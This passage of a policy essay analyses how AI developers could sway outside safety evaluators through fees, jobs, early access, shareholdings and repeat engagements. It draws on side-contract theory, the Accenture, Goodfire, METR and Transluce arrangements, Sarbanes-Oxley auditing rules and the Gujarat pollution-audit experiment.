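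Banning fees also limits how much the necessary reward rises when the stake grows. If a new law makes test results more important and the stake triples to 300, the necessary reward rises from 101.2 to 281.2 with every channel open. With fees banned, it stays at 33, because a job can't be worth more than 20 to this tester, however much the developer would like to spend. This is a considerable advantage, because the people who now reward evaluators for frankness don't adjust the reward to the stake.

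These sums assume that everyone obeys the bans. Suppose instead that the regulator discovers one secret fee in ten and fines the developer 500 each time. A developer that pays a secret fee then expects to lose 50 in fines. After providing access, it has 48 left for the fee, which is worth 43.2 to the tester. The necessary reward is 56.2, much lower than without a ban but well above 33. A fine of about 760 would make a secret fee no more attractive than a job. A regulator can therefore make up for a low rate of detection with a heavy fine, as long as it can prove the offence when it finds one. If it can never prove that a benefit had a condition, the expected fine for the condition is zero, however large the statutory fine.

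De Chiara and Schwarz find a similar shift between channels. When they let the firm and the expert enforce an explicit side deal, the firm uses bribes if they are cheap enough to arrange and jobs otherwise. Measures against one channel can therefore push the firm towards the other. They suggest that this may explain why bribery is common in developing countries, while officials in rich countries often move into industry. This is plausible, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test it.

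### Benefits that are worth more than they cost

With every channel open in the example, the necessary reward of 101.2 is larger than the stake of 100. Most models of side contracts rule this out by assuming that a transfer is worth no more to the recipient than it costs the giver. Laffont and Tirole assume that a benefit worth $1 to a regulatory agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ is positive. Their reasons include the recipient's preference for cash, the legal risk of a bribe, and the conflict between favours to an interest group and the agency's concern for public service.

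These reasons apply less well to early access, because the developer has trained the model anyway and the tester can't get that access from anyone else. In the example, access costs the developer 20 cents for each dollar of value to the tester, so λ would be −0.8.

Nobody has measured these values for AI testers, and providing access may burden the developer more than it seems to. Access takes up engineers' time, creates a risk of leaks, and lets a tester discover something unwelcome, although a developer with a secret deal has less to fear from such a discovery. Whatever the exact figures, the general point holds for any benefit that the developer can easily provide and the tester can't get elsewhere.

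Cheap benefits also weaken one of the regulator's main remedies, shrinking the stake. Suppose fees and jobs are both banned and the stake falls from 100 to 5. The necessary reward is still 13, because access costs the developer only 2, which is less than the stake. Only a stake below 2 would make access too expensive for the developer to offer.

Developers can therefore use benefits like these to get small favours from testers. A tester who would hate to hide a serious danger won't do it for a package worth 13, but might choose a milder adjective or move a caveat from the summary to an appendix, and either would help the developer a little. A regulator is unlikely to offer a reward of 13 for keeping a caveat in the summary.

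### How a promise can hold without a court

A bribe needs trust because one side has to act before the other. The developer can withhold the benefit after the tester submits a mild report, and a tester that already has the benefit can report whatever it likes.

Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis (2017), in *Relational incentive contracts with collusion*, study deals that depend on the value of future business, such as kickbacks from suppliers to a company's purchasing manager. Neither side can sue the other, but each will keep its word if it would lose more if the relationship ended than it could gain by cheating once. In a case they cite, the client held back about 20% of the price until it was satisfied with the goods. The supplier paid the client's representative a kickback only after receiving all the contract payments, which gave the representative a personal reason to make sure the supplier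 was paid.

Applied to a developer's promise, the condition is simple. Let b be what it costs the developer to keep the promise, and g what it expects to gain from each later deal with the same tester. Let δ be a number between zero and one that measures how much the developer values the next round relative to this one. The promise is believable if

b ≤ g × δ/(1 − δ).

For example, if g is 5 and δ is 0.9, the developer can credibly promise a benefit that costs it up to 45. If regulators rotate three evaluators, so that each one deals with the developer on every third model, δ becomes 0.9³, or 0.729, and the limit falls to about 13.

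Rotation and competition can weaken these deals, but they may also weaken useful cooperation. Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis find that a purchasing manager and a supplier can use the same relationship to support kickbacks and to maintain quality. Sometimes weakening the relationship both reduces corruption and improves production, but in other cases the organisation has to choose between the two. AI testing probably involves a similar trade-off, because a new evaluator has to learn how a developer's systems work before it can test them well.

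#### When the reward is public

Rotation offers less protection if other testers can see how the developer treated the last one. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a firm meets a new expert in every period, so no expert can punish it later for breaking a promise. They prove that an unwritten promise of a secret bribe fails in this case, because the next expert won't know whether the last one was paid. The firm therefore has no reason to pay, and the experts don't expect it to.

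A job is different because it is public. If the firm hires an expert who kept quiet, later experts learn that silence is rewarded, and if it refuses, they will start to report honestly. The firm and the expert can each follow the custom of the industry without discussing it, so an investigator might find no incriminating message.

There is still a limit to what the firm can promise. In De Chiara and Schwarz's numerical example, production is worth 20 to the firm and is unsafe half the time. In four out of five unsafe cases, the expert can't hide the evidence, and in the fifth, hiding it costs him 0.5. Collusion therefore gains the firm 20 in one period out of ten, or 2 per period on average. But only the expert knows whether he had anything to hide, so the firm has to pay the extra salary after every clean report, in six periods out of ten.

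Their formula then gives the largest salary premium the firm can credibly promise, which is about 2.8 when δ is 0.9 and 1.25 when δ is 0.5. When δ is 0.2, the premium is about 0.43, which is less than the expert's cost of hiding the evidence, so the two can't make a deal. Even a patient firm can promise only a small part of the 20 it gains from a single act of silence.

The usual assumption that side contracts are enforceable therefore exaggerates the danger from expensive benefits much more than the danger from cheap ones. In the rotation example, the developer could credibly promise up to 13, so it could not credibly promise a fee of 98 but could easily promise access at a cost of 2. Evaluators are also few enough that many will notice who gets invited back. A regulator that relied on the lack of a court to prevent side deals would be safest against large fees, which it could ban anyway.

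### Deals made before testing

In return for a side benefit, a tester may look less hard for evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel found that a principal who wants to prevent this must widen the gap between what she pays for evidence and what she pays for an empty report.

In the earlier example, extra work costs the tester 5 and raises its chance of finding a flaw from 20% to 40%. If the reward for finding a flaw is 50, a tester left to itself will do the work and come out 5 ahead on average.

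But the extra work exposes the developer to an additional 20% chance of losing 100, so the developer will pay up to 20 to prevent it. At an efficiency of 0.5, that payment is worth up to 10 to the tester, which would give up only 5 by agreeing. To prevent this deal, the reward has to rise from 50 to 75. If the extra work cost only 1, a reward of 55 would be enough. The problem is therefore worst for tests that need a lot of effort for a modest chance of finding something, such as elaborate searches for rare kinds of misbehaviour in AI models.

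In an earlier version of their paper, Bac and Kucuksenel reported that the principal can ignore one of the two kinds of deal, but that which one depends on the circumstances. Açıkgöz (2018), in *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard*, a master's thesis that Bac supervised, modeled a supervisor who checks on an agent's hidden effort. In that model, by contrast, a contract that prevents deals after the inspection doesn't automatically prevent deals before it, or vice versa. Preventing the earlier kind raises the principal's expected costs, and doubles them in some cases, but she no longer needs a separate incentive to make the supervisor do his job.

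An agreement to search less hard is also difficult to enforce in most professions. A side contract can depend only on what both parties can observe, which *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) assumes in its model of two people who work on a project in turn. In the paper's example, a builder can judge an architect's effort from the blueprint, but the architect doesn't watch the builder, so the two can't make a contract about how hard the builder works.

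An ordinary inspector's effort is often private in the same way. He could accept a benefit for a superficial inspection, do a thorough one anyway, and collect the official reward for what he found. An AI evaluator that works on the developer's own systems has less privacy, because the developer's logs can show how many queries it sent and when it stopped. The developer can use them to check whether the evaluator kept to the deal. A regulator with the same logs and the evaluator's original test plan could at least see that a search had ended early, though it would still have to find out why.

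### What disclosure can do

Suppose a law required developers and evaluators to publish every fee, computing credit, job and grant of early access. Readers could then decide how much to trust a report, and regulators could enforce flat bans on benefits they might otherwise miss. Evaluators might also refuse a benefit they would be embarrassed to see published.

Disclosure could also reveal patterns that no single case would show. If developers regularly hired lenient testers and avoided strict ones, the records might eventually provide evidence that the jobs depended on leniency. But AI testing offers very few cases. Suppose eight of 16 evaluators wrote mild reports and eight wrote harsh ones, and developers later hired three from the mild group and one from the harsh group. Even if the hires had nothing to do with the reports, at least three of the four would come from the mild group about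 28% of the time. A regulator couldn't punish anyone on that basis, and might wait years for a clearer result.

A list of benefits also leaves out the ones that developers withheld. To know whether a benefit depended on a mild report, a regulator has to compare what the tester received with what the same tester would have received after a harsh report, which the tester didn't write. Publishing refusals as well, such as invitations that stopped after an adverse finding, would help, but the developer could still say that it wanted different expertise this time.

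Disclosure also risks making a deal easier to keep. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the firm can show that it rewards lenient experts because the jobs it gives them are public. They add that if the authorities did nothing about bribes, a firm would choose very visible ones, because everyone could then see that it keeps its promises. A register of benefits with no rules behind it could give AI developers the same way to show that they keep theirs.

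This objection is stronger for some channels than for others. Jobs and joint papers are already public, so listing them tells other testers little. Often only the people involved know about computing credits and early access, and publishing these could reassure future testers that the developer rewards those who are friendly to it. De Chiara and Schwarz didn't study disclosure laws, and the embarrassment of appearing on a register might well outweigh the encouragement to seek such rewards. The case for publication is strongest where the regulator also has a rule to apply to what it learns.

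It may help to keep some information from the developer, above all who reported what. Baliga and Sjöström point out that collusion becomes difficult if nobody can verify whether an agent has "snitched". A developer that can't tell whether an evaluator kept quiet doesn't know whether to reward it. For instance, an evaluator could send the regulator a confidential account of its findings alongside the version it shares with the developer.

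That protection is weaker if the regulator acts on the confidential account and only one evaluator had tested for the problem, because the developer can then guess who reported it. Baliga and Sjöström also warn that secret messages fail when the principal herself may collude, since she will persuade the agent to send whichever message saves her money. A government eager to see a model released might similarly pressure an evaluator, and the public couldn't check the confidential report.

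Chiou concludes in *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* that a supervisor's hopes of a future job may make collusion worse, and that the principal responds by not fully revealing the supervisor's performance to the future employer. A regulator of AI testing would struggle to do the same, because the future employer may be the developer under test, which usually reads the findings before the regulator does.

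## Can fees, business ties and shareholdings be banned?

Fees appear in contracts, shareholdings in registers and donations in a charity's accounts, so an investigator with legal powers can generally find them. But these records seldom show the reason for a payment. The table applies the first three of the four questions to the main kinds of financial benefit.

| Kind of money | Can a regulator see it? | Can anyone prove that it depends on the findings? | Can the test do without it? |
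|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee for the test | Yes, if it can demand the contract | Rarely | Only if someone else pays |
| Fee that depends on the result | Yes, if the condition is in writing | Yes, from the contract | Yes |
| Other business with the developer | Usually, though not always the amounts | Rarely | Yes, but some large firms might stop testing |
| Shares in the developer | Yes, if holders must declare them | No proof needed, since their value follows the developer's fortunes | Yes |
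| Donations from the developer's staff | Yes, if the charity must name its donors | Rarely | Yes, if other donors replace them |

Regular business makes it easier for a deal to hold without a court to enforce it (the fourth question) than a single large fee does, because the tester can see every month whether the developer is still buying.

### Fees for the test

OpenAI says that no payment depends on a tester's results. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the contract excerpts OpenAI has published make the agreement's terms confidential. A regulator with the power to demand contracts could check it quickly.

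A ban on fees that depend on the result is easy to write and fairly easy to enforce. It also has wide support. More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on 18 September 2026 setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. One condition was that evaluators accept no payment or other reward contingent on their findings. US securities rules already forbid contingent fees for auditors.

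Taken literally, though, the letter's condition would also forbid a regulator from paying extra for proof of a dangerous flaw. That payment is the reward w in the theory of side contracts. A better rule would cover only payments from the developer and anyone acting for it, so the regulator could still reward evidence of flaws.

A regulator could ban all fees from developers. METR already accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. But a developer can still be involved in an unpaid assessment. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

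METR's donors include foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds. It also receives money from UK AISI and from a small contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. METR now bans gifts made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to such gifts, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

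### The case for letting developers pay

METR's appeal also contains the best argument against its own funding model. To judge the developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments, METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, where pay was rising fast. It said that recruitment was the main limit on its work, and that lack of money was one of the limits on recruitment. A rule that made every evaluator rely on the same few donors could leave all the evaluators short of staff.

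Developers can pay for testing on a much larger scale. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, or about $200 million a year each, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The forecast covers spending on capacity, and doesn't show how much Accenture will earn in fees. In January 2026, Accenture announced a deal to buy Faculty that would bring in more than 400 AI specialists, and Faculty had already worked on safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026).

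Speed matters too. Anthropic announced the partnership six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators. A government would need far longer to pass a law, raise a levy and set up an office to spend it. OpenAI argues more generally that outside assessment needs stable funding and that assessors should be able to get compensation for their time.

These are good reasons to spend a lot on testing, but they don't show that the developer should choose who gets the money. Anthropic partly concedes this. It pays Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the work, but says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Banning developers' fees now would therefore stop some tests that nobody else is ready to pay for. For now, a regulator could ban fees that depend on the results and allow fixed fees, provided both sides publish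 the amounts.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture probably has a larger interest in Anthropic than its fee for testing. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that Accenture would have a dedicated practice built around it. The researchers' letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, and this partnership appears to be such business.

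A consultancy in this position could lose money by reporting honestly even if the developer never threatened it. Suppose it makes a profit of 60 a year from installing the developer's models and 5 from testing them. If a harsh report puts off a tenth of its installation customers, it loses 6, which is more than it earned from the test.

The developer could also threaten to take its business elsewhere, but the threat may not be very believable. Anthropic benefits from Accenture's sales staff too, and would have to replace a partner that has thousands of trained consultants. Accenture is also large enough to survive without Anthropic. Nobody has published evidence that the business group has affected an evaluation.

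Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, saying that Accenture's understanding of how companies use AI informs its approach to safety and will inform the evaluation. The argument has some merit, because a tester that has watched banks and hospitals use Claude may think of failures that a laboratory wouldn't. But Accenture could share that knowledge as an adviser, and a firm with no Claude business to protect could write the conclusions.

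Anthropic plans to use other evaluators besides Accenture, and Accenture is to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's testing fees but wouldn't necessarily free it from commercial ties. Accenture announced a sales partnership with OpenAI a few days before announcing a similar one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

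### How the United States separated auditing from consulting

American law has dealt with a similar problem since 2002. Accounting firms used to audit companies and sell them consulting services at the same time. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

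Section 201 of the Act forbids a firm that audits a listed company from selling it certain other services during the same period:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal audit
- management or human resources functions
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

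The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can add services to the list. Auditors may still sell services that aren't on it, including most tax advice, if the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) approves them in advance. Congress removed many of the side payments, but the audited company still pays the main fee, for the audit itself.

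#### How breaches come to light

Listed companies have to publish what they pay their auditor each year under four headings: audit, audit-related work, tax and everything else. Investors can see from this when a company is buying a lot of other work from its auditor, but they can't tell from a total whether a particular job was legal. That depends on what the accountants did, which the PCAOB's inspectors can investigate by examining the firms' files.

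The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, punishes audit firms that sell forbidden services to their audit clients. In 2014, KPMG paid $8.2 million to settle charges that included selling bookkeeping and other forbidden services to affiliates of companies that it audited. PwC paid $7.9 million in 2019 over 19 engagements for 15 audit clients. The SEC found that PwC had helped one client design and install software for its financial reporting, and had described some consulting as audit work. The SEC did not have to show in either case that the firm had softened an audit in return, because selling the service was itself the offence.

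#### What happened to the quality of audits

Researchers who studied the years before the Act disagreed about whether consulting fees had harmed audits. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used the first fee disclosures, from 2001. They found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, and made larger accounting adjustments that their business didn't explain. Both are signs that managers may have manipulated the figures and that auditors may have let them.

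*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined auditors' decisions about whether to warn that a financially troubled client may not survive. Clients dislike these warnings, but the study found no significant link between them and non-audit fees. It suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no significant link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for designing information systems or for internal audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had just banned both services. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had fewer corrections, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditors more about the business.

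Later studies give the ban somewhat more support. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) examined services that auditors might hope to sell later. It found signs of weaker auditing before the Act where clients went on to buy more services, but no comparable pattern afterwards. *Auditor Independence and Fair Value Accounting* (Carcello, Neal, Reid and colleagues, 2020) found that, after the Act, companies that had probably overpaid for a business were less likely to admit the loss in their accounts if they paid their auditor high non-audit fees. Services that remained legal may therefore still have influenced auditors.

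All this evidence is indirect. Companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from those that don't, and the Act also introduced inspections, stronger audit committees and personal certification of accounts by executives, so nobody can attribute the improvement to the ban alone. The studies suggest that a ban on side business is workable, but that its benefits may be smaller than the Enron scandal led people to expect.

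The benefits could be larger in AI testing. Auditors apply detailed accounting standards and can face ruinous lawsuits, as Andersen's collapse reminded them. AI evaluators have few agreed standards, and investors have no established way to sue them for a careless report, so a commercial interest can more easily lead to a lenient judgement.

A ban could also have larger drawbacks here than in auditing. There are thousands of listed companies, so a big accounting firm can audit some and advise others. There are only a few frontier developers, and Accenture has sales partnerships with at least two of them. Under a rule like section 201, the consultancy in the example would have to give up either a profit of 60 or a profit of 5, so it would presumably stop testing. The market would have fewer conflicts of interest, but also fewer large firms doing the testing.

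### Shares in developers, and developers' shares in testers

A regulator can more easily ban testers from holding shares in the companies they test. A researcher with $200,000 of a developer's shares loses $10,000 if her report lowers their value by 5%, whether or not anyone at the developer knows her name. Owning the shares is enough to give her a financial stake in her findings, so the regulator needs to prove only that she owns them. She also doesn't need them to test a model. Developers that aren't listed on a stock market have no public share price and usually no public list of shareholders, so testers would have to declare their holdings, with penalties for lying.

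Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is an example of such a rule. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers, and it bars staff from evaluating a developer's systems if they, their spouse or a dependent have a significant financial interest in that developer.

An AI developer can also own part of a tester. Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI appointed in November 2026, had raised $50 million in April 2025. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. Menlo Ventures, which has also invested in Anthropic, led the round. Menlo's *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had already received early funding from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo runs jointly with Anthropic, and the Menlo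 partner who led the later round joined Goodfire's board.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, holds or once held shares in Goodfire, OpenAI's assessor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake. Anthropic might benefit from a report that embarrassed OpenAI, but as a shareholder it would also benefit if Goodfire pleased OpenAI and won more work from it.

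Bak-Coleman, a researcher critical of the evaluation industry, argues that the AEF-1 standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although it does require evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake. He contrasts it with the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations. An AI regulator could adapt this by letting a firm owned by a competitor run the tests and hand over the transcripts, which are fairly hard evidence, while someone else writes the conclusions.

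Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is accurate, the refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's owners weren't only after OpenAI's money. A ban on shareholdings could easily miss this kind of offer, though a developer can use it to reward a tester's owners by naming a high price for their company.

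Goodfire's role makes its independence harder to judge. Its researchers will monitor training runs, debug them and help with alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work and welcomed it as such. American auditors may not design the financial systems they audit, because they would be checking their own work. An assessor that helps to fix a model has the same difficulty in judging the result. OpenAI can hire Goodfire to improve its models without breaking any rule, but the public should be slow to count the work as an independent assessment.

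### Gifts from people who work at developers

Transluce has not yet carried out a paid evaluation, and in 2025 it took no money from AI developers as organisations. But 6% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Donors can't dictate how Transluce spends such gifts, and its policy rules out funding that would give anyone editorial control, but donors can still decide whether to give again.

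These donors' financial interest in mild reports depends on how much of the developer they own. Suppose an adverse finding would reduce a developer's value by $100 million. An engineer who owns 0.01% of the company would lose $10,000, and might well give more than that to an evaluator because she wants it to find such problems. A founder who owns 2% would lose $2 million. A large gift from one founder therefore deserves more suspicion than gifts from many junior employees, which are a poor way to buy silence unless somebody coordinates them. METR's old rule against gifts from senior decision-makers followed the same logic. Transluce's percentages don't show how many donors there were, how senior they were, or what they owned.

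Transluce is to examine OpenAI's alignment tests after receiving about five times as much in gifts from Anthropic's staff as from OpenAI's. If the gifts influenced Transluce at all, they might make it harsher on OpenAI. Transluce discloses relevant funding from a developer, its immediate competitors or their employees whenever it publishes findings about a particular system, so readers will at least know to ask about such influence.

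A ban on gifts from AI developers' employees would have cost Transluce up to 38% of its 2025 revenue, and would still have missed many people with money at stake. Transluce's policy counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they donated. The figures would not include an engineer who left in May with her shares and donated in June, or an outside investor in the same company.

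Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the real problem is the wider network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities finance evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust a "Cleaner Futures" institute with similar links to oil companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has similarly questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which leaves open the question about investors.

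Bak-Coleman's map shows connections, but it doesn't show that any donor asked for a milder report or that any evaluator wrote one. He accepts that some donors may have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. His argument is mainly about public trust, where it is persuasive. It is weak evidence of side contracts, since many of the same donors give money because they fear what AI companies might do.

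A ban on gifts from everyone with a stake would also be hard to enforce. US charities generally have to report large donors to the tax authorities but can withhold the names from the public. Donors can even give through a fund that makes the grant in its own name. If the fund's managers choose the recipients, this may help, because the donor can't reward a particular report. If the donor chooses, the fund only hides who is paying. A regulator would need to ask who directed each large gift, as METR does under its rule, and what that person owned.

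### Where money could get round a ban

A ban on direct payments wouldn't achieve much if the developer could pay a company related to the evaluator. In the earlier example, a stake of 100 required a reward of 101.2 with every channel open, and a ban on fees reduced it to 33. Suppose the developer can still give business to the evaluator's parent company, without limit and at an efficiency of 0.7. After providing access and prestige, it can spend 98 on that business, which is worth 68.6 to the evaluator. The necessary reward then rises back to 81.6.

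Faculty shows how such a tie can arise without anyone planning it. It was independent until it was bought by Accenture, which has a large Claude practice. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer. A rule that covered only Faculty's own contracts would miss the group's most important link with Anthropic. The rule has to cover the whole corporate group of both the tester and the developer. American auditing rules similarly treat a client's affiliates as part of the client.

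Another weakness is that Section 201 applies only to services a firm sells at the same time as the audit. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could wait until the report was out and then sign a consulting contract with the evaluator's parent. A ban could also cover a period before and after each test. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they date from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Four years may be too long in a field with so few qualified firms, but a year on either side would prevent the most obvious delayed payments.

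With these additions, a regulator could ban fees that depend on the result, shares in the tested company and substantial side business, and enforce each ban without proving why anyone paid. It could also bar a rival with a controlling stake in an evaluator from having any say over the evaluator's conclusions. Small investments by rivals and gifts from people with distant stakes are harder to ban without losing useful testers, so publishing them and using a second evaluator with different backers is more realistic.

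## Does the hope of the next engagement work as a payment?

A regulator can forbid a developer to pay for a mild report, but the developer will still need someone to test its next model. If the developer can choose that tester, it can offer the next engagement as a reward, which no rule on fees covers. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may not be hired again, and nobody has to tell it so beforehand.

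A harsh report can cost an evaluator more in future business than it earns from the test. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of 10 on a yearly engagement and values next year's money at 90% of this year's. The developer normally invites it back nine times in ten, and never returns to an evaluator it has dropped. Future engagements are then worth about 43 to the evaluator today. If a harsh report lowers the chance of the next invitation to 60%, they are worth only about 28, so the evaluator loses about 14, compared with the 10 it made on the test.

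The hope of another engagement costs the developer almost nothing to offer, because it was going to hire a tester anyway. It loses only if it passes over a better or cheaper one. Shrinking the developer's stake will therefore do little to discourage it from offering this reward, as with early access.

A developer can make the outside evidence milder through its choice of evaluators, even if none of them softens a finding. Evaluators honestly differ in how they interpret ambiguous results. If a developer keeps the ones whose judgement suits it and replaces the others, the more lenient evaluators will be doing most of the testing after a few rounds.

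A regulator can see whom the developer chose but not why. The developer may have wanted a biology specialist, or a team that was free in March. The developer can also choose among evaluators it doesn't pay. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluations typically happen when developers volunteer for or commission them, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

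### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when firms choose their own testers comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could disqualify any who filed false reports. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

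But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Plants in the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees on average (just under $500), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

The study covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the usual one.

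| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much? | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured again at a random 20% without warning |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year, when auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees |

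Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the usual system, usually within a few weeks of the audit. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' independent findings at the same plants.

#### What the auditors reported

In the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. A suspiciously high 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

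The reform reduced these false reports by about 80% and removed nearly 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges'. Some auditors still misreported. Under the reform, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a reformed plant than at a plant that had chosen them. The reform therefore didn't work simply by bringing in more honest firms. A stricter comparison, which also uses the colleges' readings, suggests the same but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

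Pollution then fell at the reformed plants too. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because of lower water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual system account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit.

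#### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment at a higher rate, and re-checks at the same time, and added the accuracy bonus a year later. They had too few plants to test each part separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the false reporting came from the hope of another contract and how much from low fees or the lack of checks.

The evidence on the other parts of the reform is only suggestive. When the accuracy bonus began, auditors' readings at reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, although something else could have changed at the same time. In the usual system, auditors also reported more accurately at plants where a college had recently re-checked their work. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee achieves little if the plant can still make secret payments,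 and re-checks give only a weak incentive while a reputation for leniency brings in customers. Random assignment isn't enough either if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

Low fees alone can't explain the pattern of false readings. An auditor who skipped the measurements to save money could have written down any figure, but these auditors tended to write down figures that suited the plant. They evidently wanted to please the customer, whether to secure this year's fee or next year's. The three-year limit didn't prevent this, perhaps because an auditor with a reputation for leniency could find work at other plants.

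Research on credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of future business. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

We cannot infer from the 29% figure how often AI evaluators mislead anyone. Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a market where hardly anybody read their reports, whereas journalists and rival researchers scrutinise the main AI evaluators. A second team can also remeasure a chimney's smoke more easily than it can repeat a judgement about whether a model is deceptive. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, though they believe every third-party audit market shares the underlying conflict of interest.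 The comparison within audit firms is the most relevant result for AI, because it shows that the same people can report differently when the customer no longer chooses them.

### Would a licence solve the problem?

Several American proposals would have the government license private testers, often called independent verification organisations, and leave developers to hire one. Supporters argue that these organisations would understand the technology better than a government agency could, and that competition would keep their standards high. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to have a licensed organisation assess them every six months.

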